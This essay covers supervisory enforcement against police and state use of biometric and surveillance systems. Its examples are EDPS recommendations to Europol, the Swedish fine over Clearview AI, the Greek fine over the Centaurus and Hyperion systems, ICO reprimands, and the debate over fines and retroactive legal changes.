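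A system that always returns 50 candidates will show 50 strangers when the person sought is not in the collection. If an officer picks one of them, the log does not record whether that face was ranked first or thirty-seventh. The EDPS made 29 recommendations covering all parts of the inspection. It had already recommended a threshold, so if Europol still does not set one, the obvious next step would be an order with a deadline.

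Advice given before a system is used has sometimes led to changes. After the EDPS warned that the NeoFace Watch software might be less accurate for minors, Europol excluded children under 12, according to Computer Weekly. In 2025 the EDPS gave eight opinions on planned Europol systems, several of them involving machine learning. Europol put one project, a tool for blurring children's faces, on hold because it was unclear which rules applied to training it on publicly available data.

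A supervisor can correct only what it knows about. In Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it*, former insiders describe an analysis tool called the "Pressure Cooker", which Europol allegedly concealed from the EDPS for years. Europol denies this and says it reported its systems transparently. Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT* reports that Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski told MEPs the investigation raised new points and accusations. If the allegations are true, journalists with inside sources found something that years of consultations and inspections had missed.

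### Fines in Sweden and Greece

Swedish police officers had used Clearview AI, an American service that searches for faces among billions of pictures collected from the internet, without permission from their superiors. In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the police SEK 2.5 million, about €250,000. It found that they had processed biometric data unlawfully, had not carried out an impact assessment and had done too little to prevent such use. It also ordered them to train their staff, to inform the people whose pictures had been uploaded, if secrecy rules allowed it, and to ensure as far as possible that Clearview deleted the data. The police appealed, but a Stockholm administrative court upheld the fine.

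Carrying out the order to have the data deleted depended on a company in another country. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not complied. A national authority can often do more about a foreign service by acting against the police who use it, because the police are within its jurisdiction.

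In April 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the Ministry of Migration and Asylum €175,000 over two systems in reception centres on the Aegean islands. Centaurus monitors the centres with cameras and drones, and uses software to analyse the images for unusual events. Hyperion controls who enters and leaves, using cards and fingerprints. In early 2022 civil society groups had asked the authority to investigate. The authority concluded that the ministry had not completed its impact assessments or cooperated sufficiently, and gave it three months to comply with the law.

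The decision punished the ministry for introducing the systems without a proper assessment but did not stop their use, so the residents remained under surveillance while the ministry corrected its documentation. That is a modest result after two years, but the penalty for poor cooperation is useful because a ministry could otherwise gain time by giving vague answers.

### British reprimands

In June 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began a two-year trial in which it would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases and otherwise rely on published reprimands. Commissioner John Edwards argued that a fine on a company affects its shareholders or directors, while a fine on a public body takes money from services, so the people whose data the body mishandled can be harmed again.

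Under this approach, the ICO reprimanded Surrey Police and Sussex Police in April 2023 instead of fining each force £1 million, as it had considered. More than 1,000 of their staff had downloaded an app that recorded all their phone calls. It had captured over 200,000 conversations, probably with victims, witnesses and suspects who did not know they were being recorded. By the time of the reprimands, the forces had withdrawn the app and destroyed all recordings that were not evidence.

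The ICO still issues fines and orders. In October 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing the names and roles of its entire workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the new approach. In March 2024 it issued an enforcement notice, a binding order, to the Home Office for not properly assessing how intrusive constant tracking was in a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 migrants. The pilot had ended in December 2023, so the order could improve only the rules for data the Home Office still held and for future tagging.

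The ICO reviewed the trial in December 2024 and kept the approach. It reported that published reprimands got senior managers' attention, mainly because the managers feared for their organisation's reputation, but that many bodies outside central government hardly knew about the approach. The ICO was reviewing its own policy, and its evidence came largely from the organisations it had spared from fines.

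### Does fining the state only move public money?

Edwards is right about where the money goes. One part of the Swedish state paid the fine to another, and it was less than 0.01 per cent of a police budget of about SEK 30 billion. The officers who had used Clearview did not pay it. A fine large enough to hurt would mean fewer officers or slower investigations. German law avoids the problem by exempting public authorities from fines.

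A fine paid to the treasury stays within the state, but it may still matter to a police chief because it reduces the police budget. That effect disappears if the finance ministry makes up the loss the following year. Even a small fine forces the oversight authority to prove a breach in a form the police can challenge, and a court's confirmation carries more weight than a recommendation.

There is little evidence that fines themselves change behaviour. The Dutch tax authority shut down its blacklist of suspected fraudsters in February 2020, when journalists exposed it, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million more than two years later. The British police forces withdrew their app before the reprimand, and the Home Office's pilot ended before the order. In each case, an investigation already under way may have helped end the practice.

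The British Ministry of Defence case is an equally poor test of deterrence. In December 2023 the ministry received a £350,000 fine for a smaller Afghan leak, but the sender had emailed the much larger spreadsheet almost two years earlier, so the fine could not have prevented that mistake. These cases also don't show how many other forces read about a fine and decided not to try the same thing.

An order with a deadline specifies what the police must do, so it is more likely to change a particular practice, especially if the authority returns to check. Dutch intelligence reviewers have had to repeat recommendations on similar faults for years. Fines are most useful as a threat to enforce an order or a request for information. A ministry may well ignore an order if it faces no penalty, so a country that exempts its police from fines should give the authority another way to enforce its orders,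 such as a quick application to a court.

### Changing the law after a finding

Legislators make the law that a supervisor applies, and they may decide that it was wrong. If a data protection authority orders the police to delete witness records after a year, parliament can extend the period to three years, subject to the constitution and EU law. Otherwise an unelected authority could set policy permanently.

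Some changes in the law address the fault. The French Parliament, for example, strengthened the review of surveillance algorithms after the Conseil d'État's ruling of 2021. In the Europol case, the longer sorting periods for future data were a political choice that the European Parliament and the Council could defend. The 2022 regulation also gave the EDPS the power to fine Europol for ignoring certain measures. The transitional rules are harder to justify because they applied to data already subject to an order. If an agency expects legislators to legalise its breach, it has a reason to delay compliance and lobby for a new law.

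The best defence of those rules is that deletion is irreversible and might have destroyed evidence in current investigations. That risk would justify keeping the data, with tight restrictions on its use, until a court had examined the matter. Instead, the EDPS learned after more than four years that it could not bring the case. The regulation required the Commission to review the new data rules, and the Commission's report, available from the Council of the EU, assesses their costs, benefits and effect on fundamental rights. But the Commission had itself proposed the reform of Europol, and it cannot annul a law.

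Retroactive rules that excuse a breach should therefore meet stricter conditions than rules that apply only to the future. Legislators should have to explain publicly why they disagree with the supervisor, limit the exemption to data that investigators still need, and ensure that somebody can challenge the new rules in court. In the Europol case, a person whose data Europol holds could complain to the EDPS, challenge its decision in court and argue there that the transitional rules are invalid. But few people know that they are in the datasets, so the last condition was not met in practice.

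The issue may soon return, because the Commission proposed another Europol regulation in June 2026. In *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, Bellaert (2026) writes that the proposal would expand Europol's cooperation with private companies and its access to national data without closing the existing gaps in accountability. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes it as part of a wider plan for more AI in policing. Eunews (2026) reported that the EDPS, in its opinion on the proposal, supported a stronger Europol but asked for stricter limits on purposes and storage periods and for clearer rules on supervising the systems.

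Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026) reports that the campaign group Front-Lex has asked the EDPS to ban Europol's allegedly unlawful data processing. If the EDPS did so and legislators then used the new regulation to legalise the same processing, the November judgment would probably prevent the EDPS from challenging them.
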